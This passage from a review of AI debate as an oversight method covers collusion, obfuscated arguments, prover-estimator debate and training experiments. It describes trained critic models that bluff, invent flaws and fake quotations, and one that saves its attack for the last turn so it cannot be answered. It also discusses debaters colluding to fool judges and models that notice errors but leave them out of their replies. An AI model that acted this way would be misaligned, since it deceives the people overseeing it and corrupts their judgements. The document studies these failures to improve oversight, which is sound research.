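Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, agree that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They also accept that models which are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting training with models that are not misaligned enough to collude. They aim to discourage collusion "locally", meaning that a debater which begins to go easy on its opponent loses reward, and training pushes it back towards trying to win.

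The safety case from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls for separate evidence that debaters are not colluding. In the discussion under UK AISI's post on the safety case, a co-author explains that a debater who is deliberately ignoring a flaw could get more reward by pointing it out. So if a developer can show that the debaters have little to gain from trying other strategies, that is some evidence of this. The developer only has to estimate how much reward the model is giving up, without defining scheming or reading the model's intentions. The co-author also worries about debaters colluding with an AI judge, but hopes that the judge can be a weaker model that is incapable of it.

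Nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. They also admit that their focus on exploration hacking is "mostly a hunch". A commenter on the UK AISI post objects that they are asking for too much. A model might know a password that a judge could verify instantly but no search would ever find. To guarantee that training would extract it, we would have to guarantee that the model will give us any knowledge we can check, which the commenter considers almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. The commenter also expects debaters to keep improving with further training, so it would be unclear when they had become good enough.

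The disagreement is about whether a developer can rely on the model's state at the start. Google DeepMind's approach is easier to carry out, and it is reasonable for a model with no plan to protect. But a developer needs evidence that the model is "not misaligned enough to collude", and a model that meets this condition at the start could stop meeting it as training makes it more capable. Being safe against small steps towards collusion is also little evidence of safety when the model already colludes. UK AISI's approach would cover these possibilities and also catch a critic that is merely stuck, if anyone could make it work. A partial version, which shows only that the model is not holding back certain kinds of counterargument, would still be useful to both.

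### Obfuscated arguments

Even a critic that knows everything the proposer knows and is trying hard to win can lose to a false argument. Barnes and Christiano found this when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to stop many of the dishonest debaters' tricks. For instance, to prevent a debater from shifting the meaning of an ambiguous statement, they let the opponent question a copy of that debater that did not know what had been said after the statement. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate, including the person who had built it.

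Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. The question is whether it can be divided into smaller factors. The honest debater says that it can, because a fast mathematical test shows this without finding the factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
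2. It has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that one of the first two statements is false, but not which. To identify the false one every time the range is split, the debater would have to factor the number, which the example assumes is infeasible. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. The judge can tell them apart reliably only by checking so many steps that the debate no longer saves any work.

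Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They were more concerned about the physics debates, where they saw no such difference. In their recipe for an obfuscated argument, the debater repeatedly asserts relevant claims that would each probably be true if the debater's answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. With enough of these claims, the debater has a plausible case for the answer, even though some of the claims are false.

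Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two, each with about 30 steps and less than half of the tree filled in. In places, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that one can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is not too large or because it stays correct unless many steps are wrong.

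### Why exploration alone does not help

A critic facing an obfuscated argument can truthfully say that it contains a mistake somewhere. But this isn't decisive, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. The decisive counterargument would name the faulty step, but the critic doesn't have enough computation to identify it.

More exploration is therefore unlikely to find the flaw. If one step in a billion is wrong and nothing distinguishes it from the others, a critic that checks a million steps has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. Even finding it teaches the critic very little, because the flaw in the next argument will be somewhere else, just as knowing the factors of one number doesn't help with factoring another. Exploration is more useful when the critic is withholding a counterargument, because a single success can teach it a kind of objection that it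 can use again.

A check on exploration tests whether the critic could earn much more reward with a different strategy. Such a check could also pass while false answers were winning, because no strategy the critic could feasibly run finds the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The two debaters might be at a global equilibrium among all the policies they could feasibly run, and the false answer would still win. This is why Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments as a separate requirement from evidence about exploration. The rules have to change so that a critic can win by being rightly suspicious. Exploration can then help the critic learn to do that well.

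### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its theorem, is an attempt at such rules. Alice is now called the prover, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims.
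3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The program works out what these imply about the original question and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the comparison.

In each round, Alice's reward is proportional to

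*a* × (*m* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's earlier probability, *m* is the one implied by his new estimates (or the human verdict in the last round), and *a* is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob gets the negative of this. Suppose Bob gave a claim 70%, and his probabilities for its subclaims imply only 50%. If Alice said "too high", she earns 0.2. If she said "too low", she loses 0.2. She also gets a starting reward that depends on how well her answer matches Bob's first estimate.

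Now suppose Alice gives an obfuscated argument with ten steps, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. Bob knows that one is false but not which. He can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. This gives every step a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance, so his estimates are consistent. If Alice picks a step and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that she is right and loses 0.9 the one time that she is wrong. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob has not found the flaw.

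But Bob can give the same estimates when all ten steps are true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 off on any step that Alice picks. To let an honest Alice recover, the protocol makes each round worth ρ times as much as the one before. This works if the argument is "ρ-stable", meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

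For an argument with six subclaims, ρ could be:

| How the conclusion depends on the six subclaims | ρ | Debates needed for a useful signal, with three levels (ρ³) |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in which all six steps must be true | 6 | 216 |
| "Most of these six studies support the drug", when four do | 4 | 64 |
| The same claim, when all six do | 2 | 8 |

The last column omits a constant factor. With ordinary debate and a critic who picks subclaims at random, every row would need about 6³, or 216, debates. The protocol therefore saves no debates on a proof, but it saves many on a conclusion that has more evidence than it needs.

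If an honest Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them along with the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety and suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims. A July 2026 revision corrected their definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

Their theorem also leaves open whether training would produce a good enough Bob. It shows that one exists and needs only modestly more computation than Alice, though the bound contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims, which is about 260,000 for six subclaims and a billion for ten. The proof describes how to construct this Bob, but the construction requires knowing the right answers, so nobody could carry it out. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator.

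### A trial with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether it does. They trained small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) to debate multiple-choice questions about long passages, with stronger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) standing in for the human judge. They updated the estimator in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to that judge's verdicts. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration.

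The models learned very little. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's policy barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's outputs were close to 50% at every level. The judge's verdicts were also noisy. So the theorem's conditions did not hold. The estimator was not well calibrated, the arguments were not stable, and neither side was near its best response.

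Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural and not just a matter of model size, but their evidence is weak. A run of 100 iterations gave the prover at most 20 updates, and the largest model needed four days for 120 iterations. The models also could not break a question into relevant parts, so the trial is a poor test of whether the rewards would favour honest models that can. The trial does show that writing down the right incentives is not enough to make a model learn from them. But the debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so whether prover-estimator debate protects a trained judge from obfuscated arguments remains untested.

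## Experiments that train debaters

The small models in Guan and Hou's trial barely learned to debate. More capable models do learn when they are rewarded for winning, but critics trained this way have learned to bluff as well as to find flaws.

### Early runs: more evidence, little rebuttal

The first attempts to train debaters used reading tests. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 to argue for assigned answers to questions about a passage that the judge could not read. The two debaters never saw each other's arguments, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. Training made the debaters more convincing, but their skill was not strongly linked to the judge's accuracy.

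Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, got a better result with the same kind of question. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. One defended the correct answer to a question about a short story, and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. Each gave an opening speech, read its opponent's, and then gave a second speech. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo tuned on human verdicts, could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The training program sampled two speeches from the same point in a debate, continued the debate from each, and taught the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

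This training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. But their rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both answers by models that never saw each other's arguments. It was also just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that either the debaters were not really refuting each other or the judge gained nothing from the refutations. So a judge can become more accurate because debaters supply more evidence, even if neither makes a decisive counterargument.

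The debaters in these runs also couldn't choose what to defend, so it was impossible to see whether training leads a model to give better answers.

### Gemini debaters on competition mathematics

In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer does choose its answer. The debaters were a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The researchers used half the problems for training and half for testing. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the test problems. The debaters started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

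The critic earns the share of the judge's eight votes that the proposer loses, and the program compares several critiques of the same solution. Suppose four critiques of a wrong solution leave the proposer with 7, 7, 6 and 1 votes. The critiques earn 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.875, for an average of about 0.34. The exact algorithm is proprietary, but methods of this kind strongly favour the fourth critique. Debate is supposed to achieve this if the fourth critique is the decisive counterargument, but a bluff that won seven votes would get the same reward.

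The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same model:

| How the proposer earned its reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| From the judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| From the judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| From the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. The gain is only 2 percentage points and comes from four debate runs, three runs without a critic, and one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

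They put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Accuracy fell as training went on without a critic, but stayed near its highest level with debate. This matters because developers need debate most when they have no answer key, and without one they can't tell when to stop training.

The judge also stayed reliable for longer with debate. Kenton and colleagues measured how well its verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for guessing. (Simple accuracy would be misleading because if three quarters of the answers were correct, a judge that accepted all of them would score 75%.) Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the coefficient stayed level for much longer, and the judge kept working through the solutions step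 by step.

Some of this difference might not be due to criticism. To keep debate training stable, the researchers made each update a quarter of the usual size, and only half of the training data went to the proposer's solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly may also take longer to learn how to fool the judge. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show what slower learning would do by itself.

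There is better evidence that the critic's own training matters. In preliminary runs, using a critic that did not learn produced no better results than using no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the two sides have to train together. Their comparison of checkpoints, covered earlier, suggests that both sides stopped improving well before the end of the run.

That comparison can't show whether the critic ran out of things to learn or just stopped finding them, because every critic in it came from the same run. If none of them ever used a certain counterargument, the win rates would level off just as they would if the counterargument didn't exist.

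### What the critic learned to say

Late in training, the critic mainly used two strategies. It pointed out steps the proposer had actually skipped or claims the proposer had not justified, which convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the problem's wording, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex.

One published transcript shows the first strategy working as intended. The problem gives two quantities that add up to 8 and asks for the smallest value of their product. The proposer worked out that the first quantity could not be below about 3.62, assumed it could equal 3.62, and got a product of about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic replied that 3.62 is impossible, because an equation that needs three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge checked this at length and ruled against the proposer. The correct minimum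 is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so this was a decisive counterargument, and the critic did not have to work out the correct answer to make it.

In another transcript, the proposer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence and checked a special case separately. The critic claimed that this check contradicted the rest of the solution, and the judge correctly rejected that claim. Both critiques announced a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from the critic's prompt, so the judge could not use the phrase to tell which of them was right.

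Quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but a quibble that wins even one vote earns a reward of 0.125, while a critic that concedes a solution is correct can expect close to zero. This difference is enough to explain why the critic almost completely stopped conceding.

In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic they want to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that such a critic may lie, because they care about its honesty only insofar as it affects the proposer's answer. They admit that their critic fell short of this ideal. It used bold type and capital letters, and told the judge that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

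Another of their results suggests why tricks like these are easy to learn. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, models rewarded for correct answers did much better on the training problems than on new ones. For models rewarded by the judge, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. They were discussing proposers, but the same would apply to critics. A critic can use capital letters in any critique, but pointing out that 3.62 is impossible helps with only one problem. A critic can practise bluffing in every debate, but can practise a particular kind of substantive objection only when the proposer makes that kind of mistake.

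Bluffing doesn't help a critic if an external validator, rather than a persuadable judge, checks its claim. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a specific requirement that it predicts an answer will fail, and the validator decides whether the answer meets it. But this works only when a validator can settle the claim, and researchers proposed debate partly for tasks that have no such validator.

### Why the critic had a word limit

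In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If nearly every solution loses, correct or not, the proposer's reward contains almost no information about which solutions are better.

Kenton and colleagues set word limits for this reason, and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them. The limits did not apply to its private reasoning. Runs with different limits reached similar accuracy, although with a 150-word limit the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues now think that a critic trained in debate will hack the judge unless something restrains it.

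The limit can also exclude a decisive counterargument. Suppose a proof divides a problem into six cases and overlooks a seventh. The critic may need to describe the missing case, show that it can occur and work out how it affects the answer. If that takes 250 words, the critic has to leave out part of the explanation or lose reward for including it. An incomplete explanation may win fewer of the judge's votes than a short, confident quibble, and training will then favour the quibble. The critic would learn not to make the right objection, even though it had found it in its private reasoning and had no intention of hiding it.

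It isn't clear how often this happened. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that the extra length made little difference, at least on contest problems where one sentence can often identify an error. Objections that need far more than 150 words are the most likely to be affected, but the researchers could not test longer critiques without the judge failing. A limit of this kind would probably exclude more objections in code or scientific research, where an explanation may depend on several documents.

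### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues also tested a much weaker judge. They turned off Flash Lite's step-by-step reasoning and limited its evaluations to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared three formats: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and the proposer's rebuttal.

Adding a critique made the judge's verdicts more stable and the proposer more accurate, and adding a rebuttal improved both further. With the rebuttal, the proposer did almost as well as it had under the standard judge with only a critique. Early tests with the standard judge showed no benefit from adding a rebuttal.

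The transcripts are less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the proposer's solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question, with plenty of bold type and capitals. Its valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes. In the three-turn format, the proposer answered in the same style and attacked the critic. Kenton and colleagues describe the result as a tentative positive sign for longer debates, but say that these are not the behaviours they hoped for.

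In one of these debates, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about two numbers where *x<sup>y</sup>* = *y<sup>x</sup>*. The critic named no error but told the judge to check the calculation of a derivative carefully, as though something were wrong there. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. This matches one version of the critic's prompt, under which a critic that can't find a mistake should not say so but should direct the judge to the part that most needs checking.

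The rebuttal thus saved a true answer from a false objection. This matters because a proposer will not learn to give true answers if those answers keep losing to bluffs. But a rebuttal does not help when an answer is false and the critic never mentions its flaw. So the improvement from longer debates here may be better evidence that they protect true answers than that they expose false ones.

### Qwen debaters and harsh criticism

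Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which reported more serious judge hacking. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, an older collection of competition questions. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or, in some runs, the same Qwen model as the debaters. In the shorter format, the proposer gave a solution and the critic responded. The longer format added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final turn for the critic.

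The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the correct answers, the same order as in the Gemini runs. With the stronger judge, the methods differed little because that judge could already classify almost all the solutions correctly at the start.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution, calling it incomplete or inadequate in emotive language without identifying an error. In the four-turn format, it first said that the solution appeared correct, waited for the proposer's rebuttal, and then declared the solution wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened to the stronger judge, but more slowly.

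Wells and colleagues blame the rules more than the models. The rules always rewarded the critic for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, never for honesty, and always let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They do not yet know whether such fixes would work or whether the critic would find other tricks.

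| | Gemini runs | Qwen runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters |
| Difficulty | Debaters start below 67% accuracy | Debaters have nearly mastered the problems |
| Room for the critic | 50 to 150 words, plus private reasoning of any length | 768 tokens (several hundred words) each for reasoning and speech |
| Who speaks last | Critic, or the proposer if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
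| Proposer's accuracy | Rises, then stays near its peak | Rises |
| Judge's verdicts | Steady for most of training | Increasingly reject correct solutions |
| Critic's habits | Real gaps, quibbles, bluffs | Harsh criticism without substance |

Kenton and colleagues think the difference in problem difficulty matters most. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the problems, so in their view Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. A critic that has little left to learn about mathematics can still get better at persuasion. But the two groups' results on critics are more similar than their headline findings suggest. Before Kenton and colleagues added word limits, their critic came to dominate in much the same way. When they weakened the judge, the critic bluffed even with the limits.

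Which debater speaks last may matter more than the number of turns. In the Gemini runs, the extra turn went to the proposer, who could use it to answer a bluff. In the longer Qwen debates, the critic also got an extra turn and learned to save its attack for it. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure of this, but changing only the order of the turns would be an easy way to test it.

A weak judge may also stop checking solutions. Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their debaters, found that in two of their pairings of critic and judge, the judge verified solutions far less often once a critic had spoken. It summarised the critique instead of checking it. In those pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and debate did not help. Training such a critic to win would reward it for sounding reliable.

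### A test of competition in legal argument

All of these runs involve mathematics or reading questions with known answers. In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) tried a less clear-cut task. A model drafted a legal argument, an adversary attacked it, and the model earned part of its reward if the argument survived. The adversary was an earlier copy of the model, updated from time to time. To prevent bluffing, a program checked the legal authorities that both sides cited, and invented ones counted for nothing. Kim compared this with the same training without an adversary.

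The competition made no reliable difference. An independent judge, who compared arguments without knowing which model wrote them, preferred the competitively trained model 28 times and the other 29 times, with nine ties. In a second trial with a stronger adversary, each side won 32 times. In an early test on 18 cases, the competitively trained model had a 29% advantage in withstanding attacks, but this disappeared when Kim extended the test to 29 cases.

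The samples are small. With 57 decided comparisons, a 49% result is compatible with a true win rate of about 36% to 62%, so Kim could have missed a useful benefit. Kim describes the study as a pilot and does not claim that competition never helps.

The reward was also flawed. It measured whether an argument survived by how much its citations overlapped with those in a model answer. But a capable opponent cites different authorities, the ones that support the other side. The adversary's attack, however strong, therefore had almost no effect on the score, which in practice only measured how many of the expected authorities the first model had cited. The study is better evidence of how easily a reward can fail to register counterarguments than of what happens when a model faces them.

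### Why rising accuracy is not enough

These runs give some support to the original hope about winning. Adding a critic kept Gemini proposers from learning to fool the judge, and at least some of the critic's wins came from finding real errors. But rewarding the critic for winning taught it to use whatever worked on the judge. How often it won with a decisive counterargument depended on the judge, the rules and the problems. The proposer's accuracy is a poor measure of how often this happened.

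Accuracy can rise without counterarguments. In the Gemini runs, the proposer's accuracy rose from just under 67% to 72.6% with no critic, so the judge's unaided verdicts were enough to produce that gain. The critic added only about 2 points at the peak and prevented the later decline.

Accuracy can also rise while the critic talks nonsense. Suppose a proposer gives the correct answer to a question with probability *p* and a wrong answer otherwise. If the correct answer wins with probability *t* and the wrong one with probability *f*, the formula from Mei and colleagues gives the slope towards the correct answer as

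*p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)

How quickly the proposer learns depends only on the difference between *t* and *f*. Say the judge accepts 80% of correct answers (*t*) and 50% of wrong ones (*f*), and the critic then learns a bluff that lowers these rates to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but the difference is still 30 percentage points, so the proposer learns just as quickly. Something like this probably happened in the Qwen runs, where the proposer improved as the judge got worse. If the critic wins almost every debate, though, *t* and *f* are both close to zero and the proposer has nothing left to learn from, which fits the collapse in the Gemini runs without word limits.

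Average accuracy can hide the mistakes that debate is meant to catch. For example, a proposer might initially get 340 of 1,000 problems wrong, 300 through ordinary slips and 40 through subtle mistakes that the critic never raises. If training removes 90 of the slips, accuracy rises from 66% to 75%, but all 40 subtle mistakes remain. On those 40 problems, the wrong answer may even win more often than the right one, so that training reinforces it.

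Brown and colleagues deliberately produced an uneven recovery of this kind. They gave debate training to a model that had been trained to answer questions incorrectly, and instructed both debaters to keep answering health questions incorrectly. Accuracy recovered towards the normal level on other subjects, but much more slowly on health questions. Health questions made up only about 14% of the training set, so a single accuracy figure for that set would have made the recovery look better than it was.

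The Gemini runs could show little about missing counterarguments in any case. Even a proposer trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%, so perfect verdicts would have added at most about 2.6 points to the result with debate, if that single run is a good guide to the ceiling. Most of the proposer's remaining mistakes persisted even when every wrong answer lost, so a critic could miss many decisive counterarguments and hardly affect the final score.

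A more direct measure would be a count of how often the critic names the actual error in debates where the proposer is wrong. Researchers could already do this for mathematics, using an answer key and a stronger model to read the solutions. They could also read the critic's private reasoning to see whether the critic noticed errors that it left out of its critique. Kenton and colleagues studied their transcripts qualitatively and do not report such a count. They also say they can't yet explain why debate kept the judge's verdicts stable, or why accuracy levelled off below the accuracy achieved with the correct answers.

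## Tests of what a critic knows but does not say

Researchers could count the errors a critic names to see how often it leaves one out, but they couldn't tell whether it had noticed the errors it left out. For that, they have to measure what the critic knows separately from what it says in the debate.

The obvious method is to ask the critic, outside the debate, whether the answer is wrong. The test has to include correct answers, because otherwise a critic that calls every answer wrong, as the Qwen critic learned to do, would get a perfect score. Even with correct answers included, a critic that rightly calls an answer wrong may be unable to say where the flaw is.

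### Recognising a flaw and stating it

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to compare these abilities. The researchers trained OpenAI language models on examples written by people, mostly for summarising one aspect of a text. Each model learned to write a summary, say whether a summary had any flaws, and write a critique describing a flaw. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. Because one model learned all three tasks, the researchers expected that if it could recognise a mistake in one task, it could also recognise it in the others.

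To put the abilities on a single scale, they measured how much each one helped in choosing between two answers that the model had written to the same question:

- **Producing answers:** the average quality of one answer, with no choice.
- **Recognising flaws:** the quality of the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Stating flaws:** the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers take the answer with the less serious critique.

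Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and its two attempts at a question are independent. Both attempts will be right a quarter of the time and both wrong a quarter of the time, so choosing between them matters only in the remaining half. If choosing by the model's yes-or-no judgement gives the right answer in 90% of those mixed pairs, the final accuracy is 25% + 45% = 70%. If choosing by its critiques gives the right answer in 70% of them, the final accuracy is 25% + 35% = 60%. The gap between recognising and stating is 10 percentage points.

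Saunders and colleagues found a gap of this kind for summaries, and it was about the same size in small and large models. They also found one for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. On two other tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering multiple-choice questions about a passage, the models did better with critiques than with yes-or-no judgements. Overall, critiques did not clearly improve relative to judgements as models grew.

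The reversed gaps probably come from how the researchers measured critiques. On the artificial tasks, a program checked each critique, so a model could guess that a certain digit was wrong and have the program confirm it. The model had no such help with its yes-or-no judgement. The same could happen in debate, where a critic with a reliable judge can win with an objection it is unsure of. It can therefore usefully point out flaws that it would not recognise by itself.

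A gap in the usual direction doesn't prove that the model has a specific objection it isn't stating. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize a summary's author from the writing style and guess that this author makes more mistakes, without having found a mistake in the summary. People can also tell a cat from a dog in a photograph more easily than they can explain how.

Bad luck in choosing a critique explains part of the gap. When the researchers showed people eight critiques of each summary and counted only the most serious one, the results improved but still seemed to fall short of the yes-or-no judgement. Some of the models' critiques were also very repetitive. For one summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, every critique in the published sample pointed out that "principles" was misspelled as "principals".

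The critiques were still useful. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately made hard to spot. Readers found this flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see the model's critiques.

These models learned by imitating people and got no reward for winning an argument, so they had no obvious reason to withhold anything. They still recognised more than they stated. Researchers who find the same gap in a trained debater therefore can't assume that it is hiding something.

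### Noticing an error and leaving it out

More recent studies show that what a model reports also depends on what it is asked to do. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4 and three open models on faulty science questions. The models recognised far more of the faults when asked whether a question had a problem than when asked to answer it. Inviting them to mention anything that prevented a valid answer did not close the gap.

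*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed questions that combined text and images, such as an anatomy question accompanied by a geometric diagram. On average, the models explicitly pointed out the flaw only 33.2% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 31.7% of the time, but when it did, its explanations were nearly always accurate, scoring 1.79 out of 2. The paper also compared some models' reasoning with their final replies and found that the models often identified an error correctly in their reasoning but left it out of the reply, apparently to do what the user had asked.

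A debate critic is told to look for flaws, so it has less reason to leave one out to be helpful. But the same comparison would work on a critic. If its private reasoning identifies the decisive flaw and its critique doesn't mention it, the critic knew about the flaw. It might have reached its word limit, expected the judge to reject the point, or wanted to hide it, and the reasoning may show which.

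A critic's written reasoning can show that it knew about a flaw, but can't show that it didn't. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted an error into models' written reasoning. The models sometimes carried the error through their reasoning and still gave the right final answer, so they must have corrected it without writing that down. The researchers could also distinguish these runs from error-free ones by the models' internal activations.

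### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate training could overcome an instruction to deceive. They told the proposer to solve each problem correctly in its private reasoning, then write a convincing solution with one subtle error that changed the final answer. With both the standard judge and the weakened judge, they trained this proposer alone and against a critic with the ordinary prompt. They added a run with the weakened judge in which the critic was also instructed to mislead. The judge's prompt and the rewards stayed the same in every run.

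Early in training, the proposer followed the instruction, though clumsily. It made unexplained leaps, and at least once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. One published problem asks for the smallest whole number *n* such that *n* and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. The proposer tried five cases, found that none of them worked, and then announced the answer 1024 anyway. There was no critic in this example, but the judge noticed that the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2. (The correct answer is 4096.)

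The critic instructed to mislead was vague and quibbled about the wording of problems. It often missed blatant errors or conceded that plainly faulty mathematics was correct. It is hard to tell how much of this apparent withholding was real, because the prompt told the critic to defend wrong solutions. A concession might be obedience, and a missed error might be obedience or a real oversight. Kenton and colleagues do not report how often the critic had identified the errors in its private reasoning.

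As training went on, the proposer stopped following the instruction and solved the problems instead. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this was because solving a problem correctly is an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The proposer's accuracy started much lower than usual but rose to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs with the same format. The same thing happened without a critic, so the judge's verdicts alone were enough to overcome the instruction. In that case, the proposer took about 20% of the training steps to learn to disregard it. With the standard judge, a critic again kept the verdicts reliable for longer.

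In the run where both debaters had instructions to mislead, the proposer's accuracy recovered, but the critic's bluffing did not go away. The critic made up arithmetic errors and other flaws, the weakened judge believed it, and the judge's verdicts were worse than in the ordinary debates. The rewards help explain this, because they opposed only half of the critic's instruction:

| Proposer's solution | What the critic's instruction asked for | What the reward favoured |
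|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Defend the solution | Convince the judge that it is wrong |
| Correct | Invent a flaw | Convince the judge that it is wrong |

Obeying the instruction lowered the critic's reward when the solution was wrong. When the solution was correct, the instruction and the reward both encouraged bluffing, and a judge that believed the bluffs reinforced them. Critics with the ordinary prompt also learned to bluff against this judge, so the persistent bluffing is weak evidence of how strong the instruction was.

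A better test of withholding would track how the critic treats wrong solutions. If training overcomes the instruction, the critic should stop defending them and start pointing out their errors. But the published results are the proposer's accuracy, its reward and the quality of the judge's verdicts, which could all recover even if the critic exposed errors no more often than before. As the proposer stopped making deliberate mistakes, the critic also had fewer chances to show whether it would expose them.

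### Critics trained with the correct labels

In the main debate runs, the critic's reward stopped improving early. To find out whether the critic could have done better, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the answer key. They did this in two ways:

- **Classifying:** the critic says whether the proposer's solution is correct and earns a reward if it is right.
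- **Convincing:** the critic argues to the usual judge and earns a reward if the judge reaches the right verdict.

The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, including on problems it had not trained on. But when it had to convince the judge, its reward rose only slowly.

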